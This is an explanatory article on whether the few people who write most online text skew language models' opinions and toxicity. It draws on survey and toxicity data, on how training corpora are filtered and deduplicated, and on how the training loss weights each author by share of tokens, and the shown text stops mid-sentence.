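# Prolific online posters and the opinions and toxicity of pretrained language models

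## What does it mean for prolific posters to skew a language model?

Prolific posters are the small group of people or accounts that write most of the text on a website. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. A model's opinions and manners might therefore lean toward those of the people who post the most. If so, its answer to a question about gun control would be closer to the prolific posters' answer than to the public's, and some of its rudeness would come from them.

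In *The Soul of the Writer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author expects "loudmouths" and attention-seekers to be overrepresented among the people whose writing ended up in the training text, and doubts that those who spend the most time posting are the wisest. The post mixes two comparisons: people who write with people who don't, and people who write a lot with people who write a little. Only the second concerns prolific posters, and the post offers no data for either.

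*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system that learns to predict strings. Given some text, the model estimates how likely each possible token is. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. The corpus is the collection of text on which developers train the model. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), a mathematical paper, uses Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction as its example corpus, about 4.01 million words, and supplements it with Jane Austen (601,000) and Charles Darwin (356,000). If the three were combined, Doyle would supply 81 percent of the words. This is an example of author concentration, the degree to which a few authors wrote most of the text in a collection. The definition of a corpus doesn't correct for author concentration, because it treats the text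 as a sequence of tokens regardless of who wrote them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each token of the corpus from the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. Each token serves as one training example, so Doyle's writing would provide about eleven examples for every one from Darwin's. Pretraining produces a base model. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions or match human ratings, which produces a tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

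Tuning complicates the question because it adds the influence of raters to that of posters. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the survey answers of base models and tuned models with those of American demographic groups. The base models of two companies best matched similar groups, and the researchers suggest that this might be because the models all imitate similar pools of human writers. OpenAI's tuned models best matched quite different groups. Base models are therefore a better place to look for the influence of posters.

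### The four links of the claim

The claim that prolific posters skew a language model is really a chain of four claims:

1. Prolific posters differ from other people in their opinions or their toxicity.
2. Their text reaches the corpus, in something like the proportion in which they wrote it.
3. The model's behavior follows the volume of text, so that more text from one side means more weight for that side in the output.
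4. Researchers can trace the behavior back to these posters, and not to something else that would have produced the same behavior.

All four conditions have to hold to justify the claim. It is false if prolific posters agree with everyone else, if their text never reaches the training data, or if posting more doesn't give them more influence on the model. If those three conditions hold but the skew can't be traced to prolific posters, the claim might still be true, but nobody can justify it.

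There is some reason to expect heavy and light posters to differ. *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012), a survey of research on election forecasting, summarizes work by Mustafaraj and colleagues, who found that a "vocal minority" wrote most of the content on Twitter, a "silent majority" wrote hardly any, and the two groups clearly differed politically. This finding covers one platform some fifteen years ago and does not show what a corpus contains.

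A prolific poster's effect on a language model depends on how much of their text is used in training, which can differ greatly from how much they wrote. A crawler collects web pages for a corpus, and filters then discard many of them. Bender and colleagues describe a filter for one large web corpus that discards any page containing a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex. Someone who often used those words could write a tenth of a forum's text and contribute nothing to the corpus. The filter would also remove other people's inoffensive posts on the same pages. Developers can also increase a text's share of the training data by repeating it. According to the report on *Mimir* (2026), a small language model, its developers repeated one Danish dataset four times in each pass through the training data, which turned 2.08 billion tokens into 8.32 billion.

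In the only reply to *The Soul of the Writer*, a commenter disputes the inference from how much people post to how a model behaves, arguing that the mix of authors need not matter much to what a model learns. If a powerful model learns to predict the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, it makes no difference that most chess players are worse, because later training can use the skill. This seems right about what a model is able to do, but the claim about prolific posters mostly concerns the default answer distribution, meaning the probabilities a model gives to possible answers when the prompt contains no information about who is speaking. A model that can play like Carlsen might still play like an ordinary club member when nothing in the prompt points to Carlsen. The objection is stronger for tuned models, since tuning can favor abilities that are rare in the corpus. Prompts can also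 change which abilities a model favors.

Santurkar and colleagues found that the groups OpenAI's tuned models fitted best lined up with the published demographics of the workers who had rated answers for an earlier OpenAI project. They did not conclude that the models had absorbed the raters' views, because OpenAI had not made public the data and the raters behind its commercial models. A resemblance between a model and a group of people is a reason to investigate whether the group influenced the model, but showing that it did takes more evidence.

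### How large is the skew?

The word "skew" can be made exact. Suppose that N authors wrote a collection of text. Author i wrote nᵢ words and has an opinion xᵢ, which is 1 if the author supports some policy and 0 if not. (x can equally be a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that people would see a text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.) There are two ways to take the average:

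per-person average = Σxᵢ / N

per-word average = Σnᵢxᵢ / Σnᵢ

The per-person average treats the authors as a pollster would, one person, one vote. The per-word average gives each author as many votes as words. Prolific-poster skew is the difference between them, and it has a simple form:

per-word average − per-person average = Cov(n, x) / mean of n

Cov(n, x) is the covariance, which is positive when people who write more also tend to have higher x. The formula holds because the covariance equals the average of the products nᵢxᵢ minus the mean of n times the mean of x. Dividing the first term by the mean of n gives the per-word average of x, and dividing the second gives the per-person average.

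Network scientists know this identity from the friendship paradox, the observation that your friends have, on average, more friends than you do. The sociologist Scott Feld described it in 1991. People with many friends appear on many lists of friends, so an average over the lists counts them many times. *Generalized friendship paradox in networks with tunable degree-attribute correlation* (Jo and Eom, 2014) states the formula for any trait, with the number of friends in place of the number of words. The algebra is the same in both cases because it needs only weights and traits. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) connects the friendship paradox to a wider family, the inspection paradox, in which the chance of picking an item grows with its size. In the standard example, the average class size reported by students is higher than the true average because big classes have more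 students to ask. A corpus likewise samples authors in proportion to the number of words they wrote.

With two groups the formula becomes simpler still. Let h be the prolific group's share of the people, s its share of the text, and d the difference between its average opinion and everyone else's. Then

skew = (s − h) × d

Suppose a forum has 100 posters, and 10 of them write 80 percent of the text. A policy has the support of 60 percent of these 10 and 40 percent of the other 90. Support among all posters is then 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42 percent, but support weighted by words is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 percent. The gap is (0.8 − 0.1) × 20 = 14 points, where 20 is the difference in support between the two groups. A minority position among the posters is therefore a majority position in the text.

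A weak relationship between how much people write and what they think is enough to produce this skew. If everyone within a group writes the same amount, the correlation between amount of text and support in this forum is only about 0.12, which many researchers would dismiss as weak. The extreme inequality in how much people write magnifies its effect.

But unequal posting does not cause a skew by itself. If 42 percent of each group supports the policy, support per word is also 42 percent, and it would stay there even if the 10 posters wrote 99 percent of the text. The skew can also be negative. If 40 percent of the prolific posters and 60 percent of the rest support the policy, support falls from 58 percent per person to 44 percent per word. A measure of how concentrated posting is therefore sets only an upper limit on the skew, which in this forum would be 70 points if every prolific poster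 supported the policy and nobody else did.

Survey researchers learned a similar lesson about nonresponse. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), the bias from missing answers depends on both the rate of nonresponse and the difference between those who answer and those who don't. The report cites a compilation of 59 specialized studies that found very little correlation between the rate and the bias. In another case, the Pew Research Center's usual survey had a response rate of 25 percent, and a more rigorous survey had a rate of 50 percent. Their results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. These findings don't show whether prolific posters are unusual, since posting is not much like answering the phone. They do suggest that the question has to be settled topic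 by topic, because a group can differ greatly from everyone else on some issues but not on others.

The weights also have to match the topic. Someone who writes 80 percent of a forum, all of it about gardening, adds nothing to its text on immigration, so n should count only words on the subject being studied. Schneier and Palmer (2026) note in *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* that Cicero wrote 10 percent of all surviving Latin, but his work contains 70 percent of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". Per word of text, he used it 21 times as often as the other surviving authors combined, and without him the word would be a third as common in what remains. A reader of surviving Latin could easily think that Romans in general shared a preoccupation that was largely Cicero's. His share depends on which texts survived as well as on what he wrote, much as a poster's share of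 a corpus depends on the crawler and the filters.

The per-person average counts only people who post, which is also a choice. Suppose the forum also has 900 readers who never post, 40 percent of whom support the policy. Support among all 1,000 people is then 40.2 percent, and the gap between people and text grows from 14 points to 15.8. Only the original 14 points are prolific-poster skew, because the extra 1.8 come from readers not posting and would remain if all 100 posters wrote equal amounts.

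### Authors, websites, communities and demographic groups

Much of the research on whose text dominates a corpus counts websites, online communities or demographic groups rather than authors. Applying its findings to authors requires further evidence.

Researchers have studied demographic groups extensively. Bender and colleagues point out that the developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gathered its corpus by following links posted on Reddit, and that in a 2016 survey 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews studies of how well language models represent demographic groups. The Reddit figures describe who used the site, but not how much each person posted. And because the corpus consisted of the linked pages, heavy Reddit users shaped it more by choosing other people's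 writing than by adding their own.

Researchers usually measure websites and communities by counting documents. Bender and colleagues cite an investigation of GPT-2's training data that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from subreddits, or topic forums, that Reddit had banned. Those 63,000 documents could be the work of a few dozen people or of tens of thousands. The *Mimir* report counts tokens by dataset, and ten of the 161 datasets supply 66.5 percent of the training tokens. These figures show that the training data is heavily concentrated in a few sources, but they don't measure how concentrated it is among individual writers. A large newspaper archive can dominate a corpus even if no reporter wrote more than a tiny part of it, and one person can write nearly all of a forum that makes up very little of the corpus.

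Wikipedia is one source for which there is evidence about individual authors' contributions. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), a study of how developers select training text, cites earlier research showing that relatively few people contribute most of Wikipedia's content. Developers routinely include Wikipedia in their corpora, so the training data certainly includes text that comes disproportionately from a few authors. This concentration alone doesn't show whether those people hold different opinions from other editors.

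A demographically balanced corpus would also have prolific-poster skew. Imagine two copies of the forum with 100 posters, one made up of men and the other of women. Men and women each supply half of the text, so a demographic audit would find nothing wrong, but the per-word average is still 14 points too high in both halves. Surveys of volunteering in the United States had a similar problem. According to the National Research Council, volunteers answer surveys at higher rates than other people, so surveys count too many of them. This difference appears *within* demographic groups, so the usual remedy of reweighting the sample by those groups cannot correct the overcount.

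## Do prolific posters differ from other people, and does their writing reach the training data?

The best data on prolific posters come from Twitter, now called X. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked survey respondents for their Twitter account names so that its researchers could compare people's opinions with how much they posted. *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (Wojcik and Hughes, 2019) covers 2,791 American adults. The most active 10 percent wrote 80 percent of the tweets, the same share as in the imaginary forum of 100 posters. The median member of this group posted 138 tweets a month, compared with two for the median member of the other 90 percent.

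Later counts were more lopsided. Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* found that 10 percent of users produced 92 percent of American adults' tweets between November 2019 and September 2020. Political posting is more relevant to questions about political opinion, and it is at least as concentrated as posting in general. Pew Research Center (2019) found that 6 percent of American adults with public accounts wrote 73 percent of the tweets that mentioned national politics, while the median user never mentioned it.

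These are shares of tweets, though, and a tweet may not contain its poster's own words. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* found that the top quarter of users produced 97 percent of tweets in the summer of 2021. Only 14 percent of this group's posts were original tweets, while 33 percent were replies and 49 percent were retweets of other people's posts.

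### Differences in opinion

Wojcik and Hughes compared the survey answers of the most active 10 percent with those of everyone else. The last column of the table uses the two-group formula, which multiplies the gap between these groups by 0.8 − 0.1. The formula assumes that within each group, people who post more think the same as people who post less.

| Position | Most active 10% | Other users | Gap (points) | Implied skew (points) |
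|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat, or leans Democratic | 61% | 60% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Black people get less fair treatment than white people | 64% | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants strengthen American society | 70% | 65% | 5 | 3.5 |
| Women still face significant obstacles to getting ahead | 69% | 62% | 7 | 4.9 |

These skews are small, and some may be due to chance. A tenth of the sample is only about 280 people, so the margin of error is roughly 6 points either way. On the question about immigrants, Twitter users differed more from the general public than prolific posters differed from other users. Among Twitter users, 66 percent said that immigrants strengthen the country, compared with 57 percent of all American adults.

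The two groups differed more in gender and in whether they tweeted about politics. Women made up 65 percent of the most active users and 48 percent of the rest, so by the same arithmetic they produced about 62 percent of the tweets while making up half of the users. Sixty-nine percent of the most active users said they had tweeted about politics, compared with 39 percent of users generally.

The party result did not hold up a year later. In Pew's 2020 data, 69 percent of the most active tenth of users were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 26 percent were Republicans. If Democrats were still 60 percent of all users, as in the earlier survey, the gap between heavy and light users was about 10 points and the skew about 8. The true skew was probably higher, because the most active Democrats also posted about twice as much as the most active Republicans, 157 tweets a month against 79. In 2021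 Pew compared people who had averaged at least 20 tweets a month with those who had averaged fewer. It found the two groups fairly similar in demographics and attitudes, except that 44 percent of the heavy posters were under 30, against 20 percent of the light ones.

It is hard to say how much of this movement is real, because the 2020 data cover an election campaign, the surveys used different samples, and each defined heavy and light users differently. The comparisons also sort people by all of their tweets, so they don't isolate the 6 percent who write most of the political tweets and whose opinions would dominate a collection of them. The surveys do rule out a large, general difference in opinion between people who posted a lot and people who posted a little on Twitter in those years.

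### Differences in toxicity

There is much more data on toxicity, because researchers can score posts without surveying anyone. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, in *Ex Machina* (2016), studied personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other. They trained a classifier on human judgments and ran it over 2.2 million comments from 2015, and it flagged 0.8 percent as attacks.

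Wikipedia users who made more than 100 talk-page comments that year wrote over 60 percent of all comments but only 30 percent of the attacks. Users with five or fewer comments wrote 15 percent of comments and almost half of the attacks. These shares imply that around 0.4 percent of the heavy users' comments were attacks, compared with more than 2.5 percent of the occasional users' comments. Because heavy users wrote most of the comments, a randomly chosen comment was less likely to be an attack than a comment by a randomly chosen user.

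Anonymity explains some of the pattern. Comments by unregistered users were six times as likely to be attacks as those by registered users, and nearly all of the heavy users had registered. But registered users with fewer than five comments wrote more than 18 percent of all attacks. Moderation probably contributes too. After 7 percent of attacks, moderators blocked the attacker within a week. Someone blocked in March has little chance of reaching 100 comments by December, so the pattern might be different on a site that never blocked anyone.

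Thirty-four users wrote more than 20 attacks each, and together they produced almost 9 percent of the attacks. But nearly 80 percent came from more than 9,000 people who had each made fewer than five.

Reddit seems at first to show the opposite. In *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023) collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and scored most of the English ones with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. They called an account abusive if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. These accounts made up 3.1 percent of the total but wrote 33.3 percent of all comments, an average of about 600 each, compared with about 40 for other accounts.

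The definition produces part of this result, however. An account counts as abusive for the whole 18 months if it posts a single severely toxic comment, and a person who comments 600 times has many more chances to write one than a person who comments 40 times. Even if every comment on Reddit had the same tiny chance of being severely toxic, the accounts with at least one such comment would still be unusually prolific.

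The rest of the findings fit this explanation. The researchers classed 14 million of the 559 million comments by abusive accounts as toxic, about one in 40. They found almost no correlation between how much an account posted and how toxic it was (r = 0.01). In the forum of 100 posters, a correlation this weak would produce a skew of about 1 point instead of 14, though the skew would be larger on a site where posting was more unequal.

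Kumar and colleagues also sorted about half of the abusive accounts into three groups according to their behavior:

| Group | Share of these accounts | Median comments | Median share of comments that were toxic | Share of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional abusers | 71% | 521 | 2.4% | 71% |
| Moderate abusers | 24% | 144 | 7.2% | 26% |
| Serial abusers | 4.3% | 25 | 18% | 3.1% |

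The most toxic accounts posted the least. Selection exaggerates this pattern, since one toxic comment is enough to give an account with only a few comments a high rate. But selection can't fully explain it, because 18 percent of 25 comments is four or five toxic comments. Most of the severe toxicity came from people who commented a great deal and were usually civil. So a corpus that included all of Reddit would contain a lot of toxic text by prolific posters, mainly because it would contain a lot of their writing overall.

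Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked Americans to guess what Kumar and colleagues had found. In the first of three studies, participants guessed on average that 38 percent of accounts had posted severely toxic comments, while Kumar and colleagues had found 3 percent. Participants also guessed that these accounts had written 38 percent of all comments, which was close to the 33 percent found. They confused a per-word average with a per-person average.

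Lee and colleagues conclude that a small, prolific group produces most harmful content, but the size of the group depends on the cutoff for toxicity. When they reanalyzed the Reddit data with a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the share of accounts with at least one severely toxic comment rose from 3.1 to 13.9 percent, and at 0.5 it was 33.1 percent. *Assessing the toxicity of Reddit comments*, published in PeerJ, describes a study with a different method and sample, in which 13.28 percent of more than 1.2 million users active in several communities published toxic comments. "A tiny minority" is therefore accurate for accounts that post the most extreme comments, but not for the third of accounts counted at the 0.5 threshold.

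What people post about may predict toxicity better than how much they post. PsyPost's *Politically engaged redditors tend to be more toxic* reports on an analysis of 6.3 million Reddit users. People who took part in partisan subreddits tended to be more toxic, even in conversations unrelated to politics. Heavy posters on political topics could therefore be ruder than heavy posters in general, and the near-zero correlation across all of Reddit would hide the difference.

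### How posts influence a corpus

These differences can affect a language model only if the posts influence its training data. This can happen when developers copy the posts, collect the pages that posters link to, or use well-rated posts as examples of the kind of text they want.

The clearest example of copying is Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Dolma* (2024) describes how the developers took Reddit posts dated December 2005 to March 2023 from Pushshift, a public archive. They tested several ways of arranging the posts and found that models learned better from separate posts than from whole conversations joined into one document, so each document in the Reddit part of the corpus is one post by one account. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first model that Ai2 trained on Dolma, puts the Reddit part at 377 million documents and 80 billion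 tokens, or a little under 3 percent of the corpus.

Dolma includes a lot of text by forum posters, but only a small fraction of what they wrote. Kumar and colleagues collected 2.2 billion comments from only 18 months of Reddit, almost six times the number of Reddit documents that Dolma has from more than 17 years. Dolma's developers removed most of the rest, and their choices about what to remove strongly affect whose writing remains.

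OpenAI instead built WebText, the corpus for GPT-2, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma. Karma is Reddit's count of votes for a post minus votes against it. OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, uses the same threshold.

If a Reddit user posts 5,000 links to articles in a libertarian magazine and each link gets enough votes, the corpus gains 5,000 articles by the magazine's staff and nothing written by the poster. This person's n is zero in the formula for prolific-poster skew. They have tilted the corpus only by choosing other people's writing, so a model trained on it could not pick up the poster's own manners. Posting the same link again adds nothing if developers remove duplicate URLs, whereas posting a new comment each day adds new text. Even the documents from banned subreddits in GPT-2's training data were pages that people had linked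 to from those subreddits, not posts they had written there.

The third kind of influence is less direct and has become very common in open corpora. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project to compare ways of choosing training data, trained a small classifier to recognize good web pages. The classifier's training set had about 400,000 documents, half labeled good and half random web pages. The good half combined OpenHermes 2.5, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, with high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier then scored every page in a huge web crawl, and the developers kept the top 10 percent.

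The filter worked well. A model trained on the pages it chose scored 41.0 on the project's main set of benchmarks, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia and 34.7 when they came from OpenWebText2, a later relative of OpenWebText. Developers of other models adopted the filter, so Reddit voters' judgments of what a good explanation looks like also affected which pages those models were trained on.

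*ELI5* (2019), which introduced a widely used dataset from the same subreddit, shows how selective that judgment can be. The researchers kept a question only if it and at least one of its answers each had a score of at least two. They then used only the highest-scoring answer in each thread as the reference for a good answer.

A page unrelated to Reddit can pass the DataComp-LM filter if it resembles the examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the good examples as mostly questions, answers and instructions, in contrast to encyclopedic or book-style prose. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise a page's score the most. They include "Why", "Answer:", "Question:", "ELI5" and "Edit:", which forum users write when they add to an old post. A habit of Reddit posters can therefore raise a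 page's score even if its author has never used Reddit.

If a few regulars wrote many of the top answers, their style would help determine which other people's pages a model learns from. They would have much less influence on the model's opinions, because an explanation of why the sky is blue reveals little about its author's views on immigration, and the classifier's scores depend on the form of an answer at least as much as on its content. The filter affects opinions and toxicity mainly through the pages it removes.

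### How filters change author concentration

Any filter can raise or lower the share of text that comes from prolific posters, depending on whose text it removes. In the forum where 10 of 100 posters write 80 percent of the text, for example, the prolific posters might write mostly one-line replies. If a rule against short posts removes 90 percent of their text and half of everyone else's, their share falls from 80 to 44 percent, and the 14-point skew in support for the policy falls to about 7 points. If the rule instead removes half of the prolific posters' text and 90 percent of everyone else's, the prolific posters' share rises to 95 percent and the skew rises to 17 points.

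Dolma excludes Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters and opening posts shorter than 400, which removes most casual conversation. An account with 10,000 short comments therefore contributes nothing. The rule favors people who write at length, who may or may not be the people who post often.

The best evidence about toxicity on Reddit also comes only from comments too short for Dolma. Kumar and colleagues left out comments longer than 300 characters because toxicity classifiers are unreliable on long text. They found that posting volume and toxicity are almost unrelated. This might also hold for long comments, but we can't tell from their data.

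Dolma's developers also removed comments with fewer than 3 votes, partly because low scores are more common in emotionally charged discussions. Votes are distributed about as unequally as posts. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) plotted comment scores across subreddits and found that they hardly rose until the 70th percentile and jumped only around the 95th. A vote threshold works against people who post constantly but get few votes. Such people seem to be common on Twitter. In Pew's 2021 data, the most active quarter of users typically posted 65 tweets a month and received an average of 37 likes a month in total, so a threshold of three likes per tweet would remove most of what they wrote. But regulars who know what a community enjoys will pass the threshold more easily than newcomers, and in that case the rule would increase prolific posters' share of the data.

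Toxicity filters remove a larger share of the comments of people who are more toxic. On a site like Wikipedia's talk pages, occasional visitors are more toxic than prolific posters, so a filter would slightly increase the prolific posters' share of the text. On Reddit, a filter would barely change who the text comes from. Deleting every toxic comment that Kumar and colleagues identified would have lowered the abusive accounts' share of all comments from 33.3 to 32.7 percent.

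How strict a filter is can matter more than whether one is used. Dolma's developers tried two thresholds for removing hateful or sexual text from web pages. The permissive one removed between 5.5 and 7.3 percent of the text, and the strict one removed about a third. The strict threshold produced better models, but the developers chose the permissive one to keep enough text to reach their target size. For Reddit, they also excluded 26,123 subreddits that were pornographic or that Reddit had banned. Because this exclusion applies to whole communities, it removes polite people's posts in those subreddits but keeps hostile people's posts elsewhere unless another filter removes them.

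Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is the most reliable check on influence through volume. The Dolma developers removed identical Reddit posts to get rid of "copypasta", blocks of text that users paste repeatedly as a joke. The same procedure would deal with spam and with the retweets that make up half of heavy Twitter users' posts. Web pages contain even more repetition. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a later family of models, describes a crawl of 38.7 billion documents in which 67 percent were exact copies. Deduplication reduces an opinion column reprinted in 300 newspapers to a single copy, so it counts no more than a column that ran in one. It does not reduce the influence of a columnist who writes a new column every day.

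Developers can also undo some of this. Olmo 3's developers removed the duplicates, then repeated the pages that a quality classifier rated highest, up to seven times. The classifier was derived from the DataComp-LM one, and its good examples again included answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive. In the formula, the developers multiplied each author's n by 0 to 7 according to style. Whether this concentrates the corpus among fewer authors depends on whether the writers of the highest-rated pages were already prolific.

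### What current corpora include

Ai2 copied Reddit posts into the first Dolma but no longer includes them in its main pretraining mix. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven sources for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3: filtered web pages, two collections of academic papers, two of mathematics, one of code, and Wikipedia combined with Wikibooks. None is a separate Reddit source. However, the web pages come from DataComp-LM, which used the subreddit for simple explanations to help choose them.

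Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, has 5.93 trillion tokens. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 76.1 percent, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, and code 6.9 percent. Mathematical web pages and papers from the arXiv repository make up nearly all of the rest. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 percent, so the heavy editors who write most of Wikipedia account for very little of the text.

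Forum posts can still enter the corpus through Common Crawl, which archives forums along with other websites. But the developers used only 3.15 billion of the 252.6 billion documents they started with, about one in 80. They also chose the balance of topics by training many small models on different mixtures and checking which did best on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. The chosen mixture contained far more science and software than the web does, which leaves a smaller share for other topics. A corpus built this way may contain less political argument, whether from prolific posters or anyone else.

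*DataComp-LM* suggests that developers moved away from separate collections partly because a good filter reduces the need to hand-pick forums. Adding sources such as Wikipedia, books and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange improved models trained on poorly filtered web pages. When the web pages had gone through the new filter, adding the same sources slightly lowered the score on the main benchmarks, from 31.1 to 29.9.

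Reddit comes back later in training. After the main run, the Olmo 3 developers trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens of selected text, and 5.9 percent of these were synthetic questions and answers made from Reddit posts. This conversion may preserve the facts in the posts and perhaps some of the opinions, but it probably removes insults and personal style.

This much is known about Ai2's models because the institute publishes its training data as well as its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model (Ai2, 2026). Wolfe points out in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that most models called "open" come with weights and perhaps a technical report, but no data. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish their training data either. They may use much more or much less forum text than Ai2 does, and they may filter it quite differently, so any figure for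 the share of prolific posters' writing in a leading commercial model would be a guess.

### Counting authors in a corpus

Very few people have tried to count the authors in a corpus directly. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent did so in their 2021 audit of BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books used to train several early language models, including Google's BERT. They reported that some authors contributed far more than others, but presented this as a hint that needed further research, not as a main finding. They also found thousands of duplicated books. Each extra copy gives its author more weight, so someone who wrote only a few books could appear prolific in BookCorpus.

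Vincent later worked on a larger study of authorship, *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (Precel, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), which estimated how much of the Pile, a popular open corpus, American Jews had written. The researchers were concerned that the groups that wrote the most have the most to lose economically if models learn from people's work without permission and then compete with them. The study covers five parts of the Pile whose sources name their authors: medical papers, books, arXiv papers, computer code and American court opinions. Together these make up 49 percent of the corpus.

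The method relies on surnames because the sources don't record anyone's religion. Demographers have used a list of 35 distinctively Jewish surnames since the 1940s. The researchers counted each author once per document, so a paper with four authors counts four times, and noted how many of the names were on the list. Some people with these surnames aren't Jewish, so the researchers kept only 80 to 90 percent of the matches. Most American Jews have other surnames, so they then divided by the share who have one on the list, between 9.15 and 11.18 percent. With both corrections, a thousand matches would become roughly 7,200 to 9,800.

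The last step compares this estimate with the share expected if American Jews wrote in proportion to their share of the US population, about 2 percent. The researchers adjusted the expected share for work from other countries. For example, only 27.3 percent of the arXiv papers came from the United States, so the expected share there is around half a percent. Across the datasets, they found about 2 to 6.5 times as much work by American Jews as expected.

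The estimate depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The second correction multiplies the count by about ten, so even a modest difference between Jews who have the listed surnames and Jews who don't would change the answer considerably. Precel and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The effect is large enough that its direction seems fairly reliable.

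However, the count of document-author pairs combines how many members of a group write with how much each of them writes, so it doesn't measure prolific authors. A scientist with 50 papers counts the same as 50 scientists with one paper each. The comparison is also with the whole population, most of whom have never written a scientific paper or a court opinion, so much of the excess may reflect which professions people enter. It also counts works instead of words, so a novel counts as much as a short judgment.

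But researchers could use the same lists of names to measure concentration. Grouping the entries by author instead of by surname type, and adding up the length of each person's work, would show how much of each dataset the top 10 percent of authors wrote. This would be easiest for books and papers, where authors sign their work. It would leave out web pages, and Common Crawl pages make up three quarters of the text in Dolma 3. Precel and colleagues excluded web pages from their study because they could find no usable author information for them.

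## How does the amount of text an author wrote affect what a model says?

Even if nobody knows who wrote a corpus, the training objective fixes how much weight each author gets. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, an average penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the actual next token. For a corpus of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | earlier tokens)

where wₜ is the token at position t. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

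The same sum can be sorted by author. If author i wrote nᵢ of the tokens, and Lᵢ is the average penalty on them, then

loss = Σ (nᵢ/T) × Lᵢ

Each author's weight in the training loss is their share of the tokens, and the formula doesn't include the number of people. A developer who wanted every person to count equally would have to minimize the average loss per author, Σ Lᵢ / N, which would require knowing who wrote each text.

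Suppose that posts in the forum of 100 posters often contain the words "On this policy, I am", followed by "for" or "against". Weighted by words, 56 percent of the forum supports the policy, so let 56 percent of these sentences end in "for". If the model gives "for" a probability of p, its average loss on that word is

−0.56 log p − 0.44 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.686, where 0.56/p = 0.44/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.56. A model that gave the per-person figure of 0.42 would have a loss of 0.725, and training would push p toward 0.56.

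The result holds for any text. The loss equals the unpredictability of the corpus plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the corpus. Only the divergence depends on the model, and it is zero when the probabilities match the frequencies. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* to explain why base models can imitate people. They add that the model will match people in general only if the corpus is representative. A corpus in which prolific posters are overrepresented does not meet this condition.

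An author's influence on a model's opinion of a policy depends on how often the author expresses an opinion on it. Someone who does so once in a 5,000-word essay gives the model one example of "for" or "against", while someone who does so in each of 50 short posts gives the model 50.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small language model on 10,000 articles he generated for an imaginary encyclopedia. Each article had a single author, who was not labeled. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both, including the contradictions. The model roughly reproduced this mixture. Of its new articles, 31 percent fitted the first set of beliefs, 33 percent fitted the second, and 36 percent fitted only an author who believed both. All three types of author wrote equal amounts, so the experiment doesn't test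 what happens when one type writes most of the text.

Models might also favor some answers for reasons other than frequency, such as their being true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequency would give the correct solution 50 percent of the probability. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the correct one got 44 to 49 percent, and most of the shortfall arose because the wrong solutions were shorter. When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59 percent. Political opinions are more like a consistent rule than random errors, since the people who hold them tend to repeat them in predictable ways, so frequency matching is a reasonable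 first guess for opinions.

### How a prompt changes the mixture

Users rarely see this mixture, because they give the model a prompt, and a prompt is evidence about who is writing. A model that has just read three lines of a knitting forum should expect the fourth line to come from a knitter, however little of the corpus knitters wrote. Kang and colleagues express this as an average over possible speakers, each weighted by how probable that speaker is given the text so far. For groups of authors, Bayes' rule gives the weights:

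weight of a group = (its share of the text × its likelihood of writing such a prompt) / (the sum of this product over all groups)

Suppose that prolific posters wrote 80 percent of the text, but a survey-style prompt is ten times likelier to come from the people who wrote the other 20 percent. The prolific posters' weight is then

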